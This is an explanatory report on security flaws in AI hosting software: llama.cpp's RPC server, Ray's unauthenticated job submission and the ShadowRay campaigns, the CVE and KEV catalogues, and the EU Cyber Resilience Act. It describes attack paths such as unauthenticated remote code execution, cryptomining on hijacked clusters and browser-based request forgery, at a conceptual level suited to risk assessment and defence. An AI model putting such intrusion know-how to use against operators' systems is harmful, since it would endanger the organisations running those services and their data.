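# Security flaws in AI software and its hosting: why thin testing makes unknown flaws hard to estimate

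## What AI services run on, and how software flaws are found and recorded

An AI service consists of a trained model and the software that loads it, passes requests to it and connects it to other systems. Much of that software is open source (anyone may read, copy and change it), and a good part of it began as research code or experiments. An organisation that runs a language model on its own machines, instead of renting access to one, usually builds the service from these tools.

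Suppose a hospital wants to host a language model for its doctors. A security assessor has to estimate how likely an attack on the system is to succeed and how much harm would follow. For a database that banks have run for twenty years, the assessor can look up two decades of reported flaws, fixes and independent tests. For a two-year-old inference server (the program that loads a model and answers requests to it), there may be only a handful of reports and no published tests. So short a list could mean that the software has few flaws or that hardly anyone has looked for them, and the assessor cannot tell which from the list alone.

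At two years old, the hospital's server is probably older than most AI infrastructure projects. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 676 such projects started on the code-sharing site GitHub between January 2023 and March 2026, 410 of them in 2025 or later. They found the projects through topic and keyword searches, so the count covers only a sample.

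### The layers of the stack

At the lowest level, an AI service runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the model's arithmetic. The operating system controls the GPU through software called a driver. The model and the users' requests pass through the GPU's memory. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw there can endanger everything on the machine.

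The container runtime starts containers, which are packaged programs that share one machine's kernel, and isolates them from one another. Operators rely on it to keep different teams' or customers' programs apart. Many containers start from ready-made images, so operators are also trusting whoever built the image. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives NVIDIA's images as an example.

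A cluster scheduler, such as Kubernetes, Slurm or Ray, assigns jobs to the machines in a group. It can start programs on any of them, so anyone who controls the scheduler has close to full control of the cluster.

The inference server comes next, and common ones are vLLM, SGLang, Ollama and Triton. The server takes input from users over the network, handles every question and answer in readable form, and runs on the most expensive hardware in the building.

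A gateway, such as LiteLLM, receives requests at a single address and passes them on to several models. It therefore holds the keys to all of them, the secret strings that providers use to identify paying customers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes break-ins at LiteLLM gateways among a group of attacks that included credential theft and cryptocurrency mining.

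Experiment trackers keep the history of training runs, and model stores keep the finished model files. Both may hold private data and credentials. Some model file formats also let whoever made the file include instructions that run when a program loads it, so someone with write access to the store may be able to run code on the server.

At the top, an agent framework connects the model to tools such as files, databases, web pages and sometimes a command line. It acts with the permissions the operator has given it. Dong and colleagues regard this combination of input that an attacker can influence and operations that need high privileges as the characteristic danger of AI infrastructure.

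Build systems, which are separate from the stack, assemble its containers and packages and install new versions. To do this, they hold credentials to the production cluster.

### Vulnerabilities, unsafe settings and bad answers

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone break a security rule the system should keep. Most such rules protect confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter it) or availability (the service keeps working). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a definition from Carnegie Mellon University's coordination centre for security flaws, covers unwritten rules as well as written ones. The causes of vulnerabilities include programming errors, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems.

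An exploit is code or crafted input that uses a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is an exploit written to show that the flaw is real. An unknown flaw is a vulnerability that neither the maker nor the defenders have found. If an attacker finds it first, it becomes a zero-day, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare a fix. Researchers, including Dong and colleagues, also use the word for flaws they have just discovered themselves, so a count of zero-days may include flaws that no attacker has used.

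Remote code execution means an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Denial of service means making a service unavailable by crashing it or using up its memory, processing time or network connection. Malware is software that works against the machine's owner, for instance by stealing keys. Attackers often install it after getting in through a vulnerability, but it can also arrive inside a package that the operator installs in good faith.

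IEEE's *What Is Vulnerability* explains that a vulnerability causes harm only when an attacker is capable of using it and has a path to it. Exposure is the chance and size of harm from attack, given the flaws, who can reach them and what they lead to. A flaw in the hospital's server creates little exposure if only three administrators can reach the server's network, but a great deal if the server is on the open internet.

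A system can be exposed to strangers even when its code has no errors. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but its documented setup for several users has the operator make it listen on every network interface. If the operator adds neither a login nor a firewall, strangers can use the model. *InferD* (2026) treats this as part of a wider habit among makers of AI serving tools, who assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide it. vLLM also relies on the operator for this. According to its *Security* documentation, traffic between the machines of a multi-machine installation is "insecure by default", and the operator must put those machines on an isolated network.

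Some cases are hard to classify as either an unsafe setting or a flaw in the code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, concerns a channel through which vLLM machines exchange data. An attacker who could reach the channel could take control of the server. vLLM's developers intended operators to confine the channel to a private network by entering an address, but PyTorch, the underlying library, listened on all interfaces whatever address they entered. This is a flaw in the code because an operator could choose the safe setting and still get the unsafe behaviour. Isolating the whole network, as the documentation asked, would still have kept outsiders away.

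Wrong, biased or dangerous answers from a model are a separate problem that this report does not cover. A model that writes a destructive command has given a bad answer, but if the agent framework lets a stranger's message trigger that command on the host, against the operator's rules, the framework has a vulnerability.

### How a flaw becomes known

Flaws come to light because somebody looks, or because an attacker gives one away by using it. Four ways of looking matter for the hospital:

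- A penetration test is an authorised attempt, limited in time and scope, to break into a system and report how.
- In a code audit, reviewers read the program's source, often with the help of automated tools, in search of security errors.
- Fuzzing feeds a program very many varied inputs and watches for crashes and other failures.
- A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the vulnerabilities they report.

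Any of them can show that a flaw exists, and none can show that no others remain.

The steps after a flaw is discovered follow a fairly settled order, which CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts from an international standard. The finder reports the flaw to the maker, or to a coordinator that mediates between the parties. The maker checks the report, ranks it against others, then develops and tests a fix. The flaw and the fix then become public. Finally, operators install the fix on their systems. The flaw stays in the hospital's server until the hospital does this.

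The CVE Program's *CVE DQAF Role Inventory* lists separate roles for finding flaws inside the organisation, managing incoming reports, reproducing the flaw, writing the fix and writing the public record. A large software company can staff all of these, but a project with two volunteers has to divide them between two people or leave some undone.

### The public catalogue

A flaw that becomes public normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an entry with its own number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit, runs the CVE programme, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. Software makers, open-source projects, bug bounty companies and research groups are among the organisations authorised to assign the numbers.

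The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) let the assigner whose remit fits best, often the product's maker, decide first whether a flaw gets a CVE number. If that assigner refuses, or does not respond for 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising body must judge the case and, if it finds a vulnerability, have someone else assign the number. This means a maker cannot keep a public flaw out of the catalogue simply by ignoring it. An entry does not have to wait for a fix, and assigners may not reject a case merely because the product is AI.

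CVE assigners should normally count an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, but they may decline if the default is consistently documented and widely known. They should not count a documented settings change that an authorised user makes. On this reading, an operator who opens Ollama to the network creates a real danger that would ordinarily get no CVE. vLLM leaves traffic between machines unprotected by default and documents this, so an assigner could decide either way.

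Several other rules affect what an assessor will find in the catalogue:

- Sheer flooding of a service with traffic should not count as a vulnerability, though a missing defence against flooding may.
- Ordinary malware never counts. A legitimate product that somebody has tampered with to make it malicious may.
- Products that were never publicly available should get no entries, so the scripts that the hospital's own staff write to join the tools together will not appear.
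- Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number, while separately written code with a similar mistake gets a number for each product.
- An entry presupposes that the flaw is public or soon will be. A maker who repairs something quietly may leave no trace.

So the number of entries for a product depends on how flaws are reported and recorded, as well as on how many flaws there are. Anyone who disagrees with an entry may dispute it, and the entry can then carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. Assigners can also reject a published entry if it turns out that no vulnerability exists.

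### Severity scores and the list of exploited flaws

Most entries carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In its current versions, scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical. A worked case shows where the number comes from. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM with a score of 7.5. The attacker works over the network, needs no special conditions, no account and no help from a user, and each of those answers has a fixed weight. Under version 3.1 of the system they combine to an exploitability of

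8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

The scorer rated the effect on availability high (weight 0.56) and the effects on confidentiality and integrity as none. This gives an impact score of 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. The sum of the impact and exploitability scores, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5.

That calculation doesn't depend on the hospital. The flaw affects only installations spread over several machines, so a hospital with a single server could disregard it, but the score would still be 7.5. The entry is titled "Data exposure", yet the score puts all the harm under availability, which is a good reason to read the entry as well as the score. CVSS has optional parts for threat activity and local circumstances, but the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds scores and product details to CVE entries, assesses only the base part. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states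 that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." When a maker publishes no details about a flaw, NVD's policy is to assume the worst and score the flaw 10.0, so a very high score can reflect missing information.

Scores have also become patchier. The US standards agency NIST, which maintains the database, previously aimed to analyse every entry. It stopped doing so in April 2026, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It now analyses selected groups of entries first, and no longer routinely adds its own score where the submitter has supplied one. A flaw in a little-known AI tool may therefore have only a score from the tool's maker, or none. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cited a forecast of 96,000 new entries for the year and named AI-assisted research as a cause. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had already passed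 100,000 by 18 November.

CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear action for defenders to take, such as an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a honeypot (a decoy system meant to attract attackers). Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a proof of concept do not count.

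Under the first condition, an unsafe setting in an AI tool cannot enter the catalogue without a CVE, however often attackers exploit it. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that attackers are not exploiting it, and the evidence is even weaker where few defenders are watching for attacks.

US federal civilian agencies have to act on the list of exploited flaws. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June sets the urgency of a fix by four factors: whether the affected system is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control they gain. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reported that the directive shortened the window for fixes to three days. The hospital could use the same factors, but it could check only public reachability for software whose flaws are still unknown, because the other three describe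 a flaw that somebody has already found.

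## What the label "experimental" says about security

Some of the tools the hospital considers will carry a label such as "experimental", "preview", "proof of concept" or "research framework". Makers use these words for four purposes:

- to warn users where not to run the software
- to limit the support they promise
- to disclaim legal liability
- to describe the code as unfinished and probably flawed

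The label "experimental" is good evidence of how much support the makers will give, what liability they accept, and what conditions they built the software for, because they decide the first two and know the third. It is much weaker evidence about the state of the code, which can only be known by testing, and the maker of an experimental tool may have done little of that. "Insecure" could mean that the developers know of twenty flaws and have not fixed them, that they have never looked for flaws, or only that the program has no login.

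The legal disclaimer is reliable but doesn't help the hospital choose between tools, because open-source licences normally disclaim all warranties. Even the Linux kernel, which runs a large share of the world's servers, comes without a warranty.

### What a mature product comes with

A mature enterprise product normally comes with a security response team, a list of the versions that still receive fixes, published advisories, and repeated tests by outsiders. The customer can usually hold the maker to some of these by contract. An assessor can check them, though they don't guarantee that the code is sound.

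The free program llama.cpp, which runs language models on anything from a laptop to a server, is a useful comparison because so much other software depends on it. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes it as the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects. An organization such as a hospital may well be running llama.cpp without knowing it.

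A team of volunteers maintains llama.cpp "on a reasonable-effort basis", according to the copy of its *Security Policy* that the Linux distribution Debian ships with build 8064. The volunteers ask anyone who finds a flaw to allow at least 90 days for a fix. They want a working proof of concept with every report, refuse reports written entirely by AI, and are looking for people to help review reports. The policy lists no supported versions.

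Under llama.cpp's security policy, a bug in the bundled server doesn't count as a vulnerability if it affects a feature marked as experimental, affects a feature the developers don't recommend for untrusted environments, or leads to denial of service. In January 2026 the developers merged a change to the policy titled "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability".

These are sensible rules for volunteers with limited time, but they affect any count of flaws. If a stranger can hang the hospital's server, the doctors lose the service, whatever the project calls the bug. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports such a flaw, CVE-2026-137057, which let anyone who could reach the ordinary server hang it and exhaust its memory. The flaw is rated high severity, yet under the policy shipped with build 8064 it would not have been a valid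 vulnerability report. An assessor who relies on the project's definition will therefore count fewer flaws than one who uses the public CVE catalogue.

A large company's response team doesn't necessarily investigate every flaw it tracks. Red Hat, which sells and supports Linux for businesses, opened a tracking entry for a critical llama.cpp flaw on 1 April 2026, the day the flaw became public (Red Hat, 2026). In August it opened another for a different llama.cpp flaw in a community-maintained package, but said such entries were made "on a best effort basis" and left the package's maintainers to find out whether the package was affected. The hospital therefore needs to know which level of support covers each component, not just who distributes it.

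### The warning on llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp has an optional RPC server that lets an operator split a model across several computers. RPC stands for "remote procedure call", a request from one machine for another to carry out an operation. The operator starts the server on each helper machine, and the main machine sends it part of the arithmetic. In the documentation, llama.cpp's developers call the feature a proof of concept, describe it as "fragile and insecure", and warn, "Never run the RPC server on an open network or in a sensitive environment!"

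A hospital is clearly a sensitive environment, so the warning rules out using the feature there. But an assessor can't learn from the warning what is wrong with the feature, and somebody had to read the code to find out.

Chris Rohlf examined the GGML RPC server in the summer of 2025. *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Rohlf, 2025) describes the code that reads incoming messages as simple and "mostly sane". The design worried him more because the server had no login and no sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can touch). He expected to find more flaws in the deeper code that the messages reach. Public fuzzing tools for llama.cpp existed, but none targeted the RPC server, so he wrote one. It immediately triggered crashes from several bugs that he judged unexploitable, and he had to fix or work around them before he could test the deeper code.

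Rohlf also found that the project had stopped issuing security advisories for the RPC server until its developers had more confidence in the implementation. So the experimental status directly reduced the record of flaws. Someone who found no recent advisories for this component that summer could not have inferred from their absence that the code was secure.

The public catalogue shows that the RPC server had serious flaws both before and after Rohlf's review. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw rated 9.8 that could let an attacker write to memory addresses of their choice. The flaw of 1 April 2026 let anyone who could connect to the server read and write its memory and run code without logging in, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026). Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) records a third flaw, rated 9.2.

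That third entry appeared on 21 August 2026, but the flaw it describes affects only builds before b8585. Tokarev and Itach were already checking a later build, b9445, on 1 June, so the repaired software was available at least eleven weeks before the catalogue listed the flaw. Regular updates would have protected a hospital from the flaw during those weeks, even if its staff didn't know the flaw existed. A hospital that waited for a published flaw before updating would have stayed vulnerable.

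Support was also limited in practice. Two more entries, Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86317* (2026), describe medium-severity flaws in the RPC server. Both note that the finder's report to the project was "closed automatically due to inactivity". A timer closed the reports, so the closures don't show that anyone examined them and found them wrong. VulDB, an outside organisation, assigned both CVE numbers, so the flaws entered the catalogue anyway.

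### The flaw of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVE numbers, disclosed another critical flaw in the RPC server, CVE-2026-137567. The server skipped a check on where it was copying data. Anyone who could reach the server could crash it or possibly run their own code on it, again without logging in. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reproduces the US database's description, lists builds from b11450 up to the fix in b12658 as affected. It gives a score of 9.3 under version 4.0 of the scoring system. Faisal's news report gives 9.8, the version 3.1 score for the same inputs.

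The developers released the fixed build on 24 November, two days before the disclosure. Faisal found no reports of exploitation and no public exploit. The flaw affects only machines that run the RPC server, so a hospital that runs its model on a single machine would normally have nothing to fix.

The warning was useful advice, because operators who followed it and kept the RPC server off open networks did not expose this flaw to strangers. It was much less useful as a description of the code. The same warning came with build 8064, which did not have the November flaw but did have the two critical flaws that entered the catalogue in April and August. The word "insecure" was accurate for both versions, but nobody could have told from it which flaws each one had.

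The code changes so quickly that any fixed description of it is unreliable. Tokarev and Itach checked build b9445 on 1 June. By 24 November, 176 days later, the build number had risen by 3,213 to b12658, or about 18 a day. If the pace was steady, the November flaw entered the code around the middle of September, so even a perfect test of the RPC server in July would have missed it.

### Flaws in the parts without the label

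There is some reason to doubt that the label "experimental" reliably describes the state of the code. If it did, the parts of llama.cpp without the label should look clearly better. Tokarev and Itach audited places where other software passes work to llama.cpp's core and found ten vulnerabilities. Two of these, rated 9.2, were in the ordinary server that answers users' requests, in an option that unloads the model when nobody is using it.

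The two researchers could not complete the disclosure process with the project's maintainers, so they asked VulnCheck for CVE numbers. Five of the ten flaws, including both of those in the server, were still unpatched in the build they checked on 1 June, and the researchers published their own patches for those five.

An assessor therefore cannot treat a missing label as a sign of safety. The limits on support also reach well beyond the part that the developers call a proof of concept. But the evidence doesn't show that the ordinary server is as flawed as the RPC server, because different people searched the two parts, with different methods and for different lengths of time, and nobody has compared the number of flaws found per hour.

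llama.cpp's security policy advises operators on untrusted networks to avoid both the RPC server and the ordinary server. Only the RPC server has a "proof of concept" banner, so someone who saw the banner but not the policy could easily assume that the developers had built the ordinary server for the open internet.

### Whether the warning reaches the operator

There is a good case for letting developers release software in this state. Splitting a model across several cheap machines is useful to researchers and hobbyists, who can test the software and send in fixes, as Rohlf did. If the developers had to finish the security work first, they might never release the feature, or might release it without disclosing its problems. With a plain warning, they can tell users the truth with very little effort. After finding several weaknesses, Rohlf still agreed with the maintainers that the server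 should stay off public networks until somebody had improved it. The makers of Ray, the cluster scheduler, similarly say that it belongs in a controlled network.

The warning protects only operators who see it and act on it. People who install the RPC server from llama.cpp's instructions will probably see it, because it is at the top of the page. Many others run the software as part of another program and may not see the warning.

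Tutorials from other companies sometimes repeat the warning, but only if someone decides to include it. The chip designer Arm publishes a tutorial on running llama.cpp's RPC feature across rented Amazon machines. Arm's *Configure the worker nodes* warns that the feature is not secure by default and should never be exposed to the open internet. It also points readers to the relevant firewall settings on Amazon's service, which makes its warning more practical than the original.

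Other products have their own commands for the feature. LocalAI is a package for running models on one's own machines, and its *P2P / Federated Inference* describes how to start llama.cpp RPC workers with a LocalAI command and a shared token. Users who follow those steps don't need to open llama.cpp's documentation, so how much they learn about the risk depends on what LocalAI's developers tell them and whether those developers keep up with changes in llama.cpp.

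The link is weaker still when developers copy code instead of including a whole program. The Hacker News (2025) reported flaws in inference software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft and in open-source projects such as vLLM and SGLang. All of them came from the same unsafe way of reading network messages, which used a Python data format that can carry instructions to run. The pattern had spread as developers reused code from other projects. A developer who copies a file also copies the flaw, but not any warning in the original project's documentation.

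Oligo Security, the company that traced these flaws, reports that Meta repaired its code in October 2024 and that repairs to vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM followed in May 2025. Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, which Oligo describes as "a research framework", was still vulnerable when Oligo published its findings in November 2025.

A research tool and a product from one of the world's largest companies contained the same mistake, and they differed more clearly in whether anyone fixed it. That fits the idea that an experimental label is better evidence about support than about flaws. The evidence is thin, however, because the comparison includes only one research framework, and SGLang, which isn't labeled experimental, had not fully fixed the problem either. Oligo also found thousands of network sockets of the same general type open to the internet, although an open socket doesn't by itself show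 that the program behind it is vulnerable.

### OpenClaw and its imitators

Warnings have even less time to work when a tool suddenly becomes popular. OpenClaw, an agent framework formerly called Clawdbot, began as a personal project and reached mass use within weeks. Developers can take several years to set up a response team, supported versions and regular outside tests, so a project that spreads this quickly has many users before it can have any of these.

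OpenClaw's popularity also produced imitations. In the sample that Dong and colleagues collected, developers started 53 agent projects in February 2026 alone. The researchers judged 36 of these to be similar to OpenClaw, 9 partly similar and 8 different. The similarity does not prove that anyone copied code, but it does mean that developers were repeatedly building the same sort of high-privilege tool, and a design mistake could recur in each version.

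Many of the imitations seem to have stopped receiving updates almost immediately. Of the 688 projects in the full sample, 428 (62%) were last updated in March 2026, but only 6 of those 428 resembled OpenClaw. If those six belong to the group of 36, then 30 of the 36 imitations received no update in the month after their creation. A user who installed one of them could be left with an abandoned copy of a young design and nobody to fix its flaws.

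The public CVE catalogue lists only some of the flaws in such projects. Dong and colleagues built an AI system to look for known kinds of flaw in new places, and tested it on 20 projects and, separately, on OpenClaw. In total, it found more than 20 previously unreported vulnerabilities. By publication, maintainers had acknowledged 11, and four had CVE numbers. An assessor who counted only catalogue entries would have seen fewer than one in five of the flaws this search found.

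### Unfinished software in European law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and connected devices that businesses supply on the EU market. It recognizes test versions as a category, but calling software "experimental" is not enough to meet its conditions for that category.

Under Article 4, national authorities may not block unfinished software merely because it fails the Act's requirements, provided that:

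- the maker supplies it only for the limited period that testing requires
- a visible sign states clearly that it does not comply with the Act
- the maker does not offer it for any purpose other than testing

The Act's preamble lists alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples of test versions. Under the preamble, makers should also assess the risks before releasing a test version and meet the security requirements as far as they can. A company that sold an AI gateway for two years with "preview" in its name would have trouble meeting these terms. Paying customers who use the gateway in production are not testing it, and the label is not evidence that it complies.

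Many volunteer projects fall outside the Act for a different reason. The Act covers software that a business supplies commercially, and its preamble does not count free and open-source software as a commercial supply if the makers do not monetise it. An unpaid developer therefore has no duties under the Act, whether the project is a rough prototype or has millions of users, but a company that sells the same code has the full duties of a manufacturer.

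The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it cannot be fined for breaking the Act.

Companies that build unpaid developers' work into their own products are responsible for it. They must exercise due diligence over each component and report any vulnerability they find to whoever maintains it. This partly solves the problem of lost warnings. A company that sells a product containing llama.cpp cannot defend itself by pointing to a caution in llama.cpp's documentation, because the finished product has to meet the requirements. The hospital benefits if it buys such a product, but if it downloads llama.cpp and runs it for its own staff, there may be no manufacturer in the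 chain.

In the text as adopted, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026, including those in products already on the market. After learning of an exploited flaw, they have 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. They must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Most of the remaining requirements, including those on secure design and the terms for unfinished software, apply from 11 December 2027.

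For now, the Act can reveal flaws that attackers are already exploiting in commercial products. Manufacturers must report these flaws to the authorities first, and must also inform affected users. The reporting duty would not cover a flaw with no known exploitation, such as the one in llama.cpp's RPC server, or a flaw that nobody has found.

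## When a maker says the flaw is intended: the case of Ray

llama.cpp's developers leave some bugs out of their definition of a vulnerability. Anyscale, the company that develops and maintains the cluster scheduler Ray, left out something much larger: for years, anyone who could connect to a Ray cluster could run programs on it without logging in. Attackers have taken over hundreds of clusters this way. Anyscale's position is that Ray was working as designed and that the missing login was not a flaw.

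### What Ray does

Ray divides a large computing task, such as training a model, among a cluster of machines. A user submits a "job", which is a program or command to run, and Ray starts it on the cluster. Anyone allowed to submit a job can therefore run any program on those machines. Ray's security documentation warns that Ray treats a malware installation no differently from an experiment, and that it doesn't try to isolate jobs in the same cluster from one another.

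Ray can accept jobs through a web dashboard, which had no built-in login until November 2025. If the hospital had used Ray to spread its model over several machines, an infected office computer that could reach the dashboard could have run programs on the same machines that handle doctors' questions.

In 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. One of them, a missing login reported by Bishop Fox, became CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still carries the tag "Disputed" and records the maker's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside "a strictly controlled network environment".

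### Anyscale's argument

The company set out its reasons in Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). The argument has four premises, the third of which is implicit:

1. Ray's purpose is to run whatever code its clients send.
2. Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, and the documentation tells operators to keep untrusted machines from reaching it.
3. A vulnerability gives someone a power that the system's rules deny them.
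4. By design, anyone who can reach the dashboard already has the power to run code.

So a stranger who runs code on an open cluster has broken none of Ray's rules, and the operator made the mistake by letting the stranger in.

Anyscale applied the same reasoning to the other four reports, so by its reasoning none of the five described a vulnerability. One concerned a malformed web request that made the dashboard run code. The developers fixed it but called it a bug rather than a vulnerability, because anyone able to send that request could have openly used Ray to run the same code.

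The company had not added a login because it feared that users would trust a login too much and neglect the network controls that actually protected them. But it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add one as an extra layer of defence.

Nobody disputes the first premise, and the fourth accurately describes the design. Other projects reason similarly. Curl's maintainers, for example, reject reports about behaviour that their documentation describes. The third premise is close to the usual definition of a vulnerability, but CERT/CC's version includes unwritten rules. Practically every operator has a rule, written or not, that strangers may not run programs on its machines.

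The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. A maker can hand a security duty to operators only if they know about it and the maker's other instructions don't lead them to break it.

### Oligo Security's argument

Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, attacked the argument at this point. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, from March 2024, makes a case that also comes down to four premises:

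1. Many operators follow default settings and sample configurations, and do not know the security documentation.
2. Those defaults and samples can leave the dashboard open to other machines without a login.
3. Strangers can therefore run code on real clusters, and attackers are doing so.
4. Many security scanners ignore disputed entries, so operators who rely on a scanner get no warning.

Oligo concludes that the behaviour is a vulnerability in practice, and that the dispute makes it more dangerous.

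The evidence for the first premise is informal. Oligo's researchers spoke to industry experts who had not heard of the CVE and did not know that the dashboard could accept jobs. For the second premise, they cited ready-made deployment templates on GitHub and Ray's official Kubernetes guide, which they said encouraged people to expose the dashboard. If they were right about the guide, Ray's own instructions undermined the condition that Anyscale's argument depends on. Oligo's evidence suggests that the default was neither consistently documented nor widely known, in which case the exception for insecure defaults in the CVE Program's current rules would not cover it.

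Oligo did not name the scanners that missed the flaw or measure what share of them did, but the databases that scanners draw on offer some support for its claim. A "disputed" tag means only that the CVE Program takes no side, yet Google's OSV database had no entry for the flaw when Oligo looked in 2024. OSV now has an entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, but it lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, although later versions behaved the same way. A scanner that matched version numbers against this list would not flag a cluster running version 2.40. GitHub did not review its own advisory for the flaw, listed in OSV as *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2*, until 30 September 2025, 22 months after the CVE became public.

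Even a search by type of flaw could miss the entry. NVD files it under server-side request forgery, which means tricking a server into sending requests on an attacker's behalf, but the entry describes an attacker running code by submitting a job.

Oligo's case has a real weakness, because its first three premises show that many installations are dangerous, not that the program itself is flawed. Careless operators can open almost any database or remote administration tool to strangers, and if we said each of those tools had a vulnerability, the word would no longer distinguish good software from bad. Oligo also has a commercial interest in attacks that ordinary scanners miss. But Oligo doesn't have to show that every misused tool is flawed, only that a maker shares responsibility for what happens when people install software the way its guides and defaults suggest, and that is hard to reject.

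### Two campaigns and a separate flaw

Oligo's 2024 article described the first campaign, which it named ShadowRay. Attackers submitted jobs to open dashboards and installed cryptocurrency miners, which use the victim's processors to earn digital money. They also stole password hashes. Oligo found database credentials on the compromised machines, along with access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Stripe accounts. The victims included educational, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations.

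MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The starting date is uncertain because MITRE took it from Oligo, which inferred it. The earliest miner Oligo's researchers noticed dated from 21 February 2024. They then found that the internet address involved had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023. An open port doesn't show that anyone had broken in by then. If someone had, the attacks began before the flaw entered the catalogue in November 2023.

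Anyscale told reporters that it knew of no customer reports of related malicious activity, according to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*. This is weak evidence about the free version, because Anyscale's paying customers use a hosted service with its own authentication. The company responded by releasing a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to outsiders. The tool does not add a login, although TechTarget called it an authentication tool.

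The second campaign came to light in early November 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, attributed it to new attackers who called themselves IronErn440. Once inside a cluster, the attackers used Ray's normal scheduling functions to start their malware on every machine in it. They then used the captured clusters to search the internet for more open dashboards. To avoid notice, they limited their mining to about 60% of the processors and named their programs after ordinary system services.

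The attackers distributed and updated their malware through the code-sharing site GitLab. GitLab removed their account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them a week later, but they opened another account within two hours. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines, and Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of renting its hardware at over $3 million a year. A server they examined gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and data. The attackers had also installed a tool for denial-of-service attacks on other people's websites.

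The attacks did not require a programming error in Ray. Lumelsky and Elbaz themselves wrote that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", which Anyscale could have quoted in its defence.

Reports emerged in August 2026 of attacks on a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which mainly endangered developers who ran Ray on their own computers. Ray rejected requests that appeared to come from a browser, to stop web pages from submitting jobs. But pages in Firefox and Safari could disguise their requests, and a second technique made the browser treat the attacker's site as part of the developer's own machine. An attacker could then run commands on the computer of a developer who visited a malicious page or saw a malicious advertisement. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August and gave federal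 agencies until 20 August to act.

This time Anyscale agreed there was a vulnerability. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, called the listing accurate and urged users to upgrade to version 2.52.0 or later. The fix had been available since 26 November 2025, almost nine months before the listing. Anyscale could accept this flaw without giving up its earlier argument because Ray had a rule against requests from web pages, and the check that enforced it didn't work.

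Still, the two cases are hard to separate completely. The project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), attributes the browser flaw to the "longstanding decision" not to require authentication. It adds that an attacker could use a browser inside a company's private network to reach other Ray installations there. This is the best evidence against Anyscale's second premise, because an operator could have followed the documentation and kept the cluster off the internet, yet still have lost control of it when an employee with access to the network opened a malicious web page.

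### Exposed, vulnerable and compromised servers

The most widely repeated number from the second campaign is Lumelsky and Elbaz's figure of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Some secondary accounts say attackers compromised all of them, which the original does not support. A server is exposed if strangers can reach it. It is vulnerable if they can also run code on it, which a login placed in front of Ray by the operator may prevent. It is compromised only if someone has broken in.

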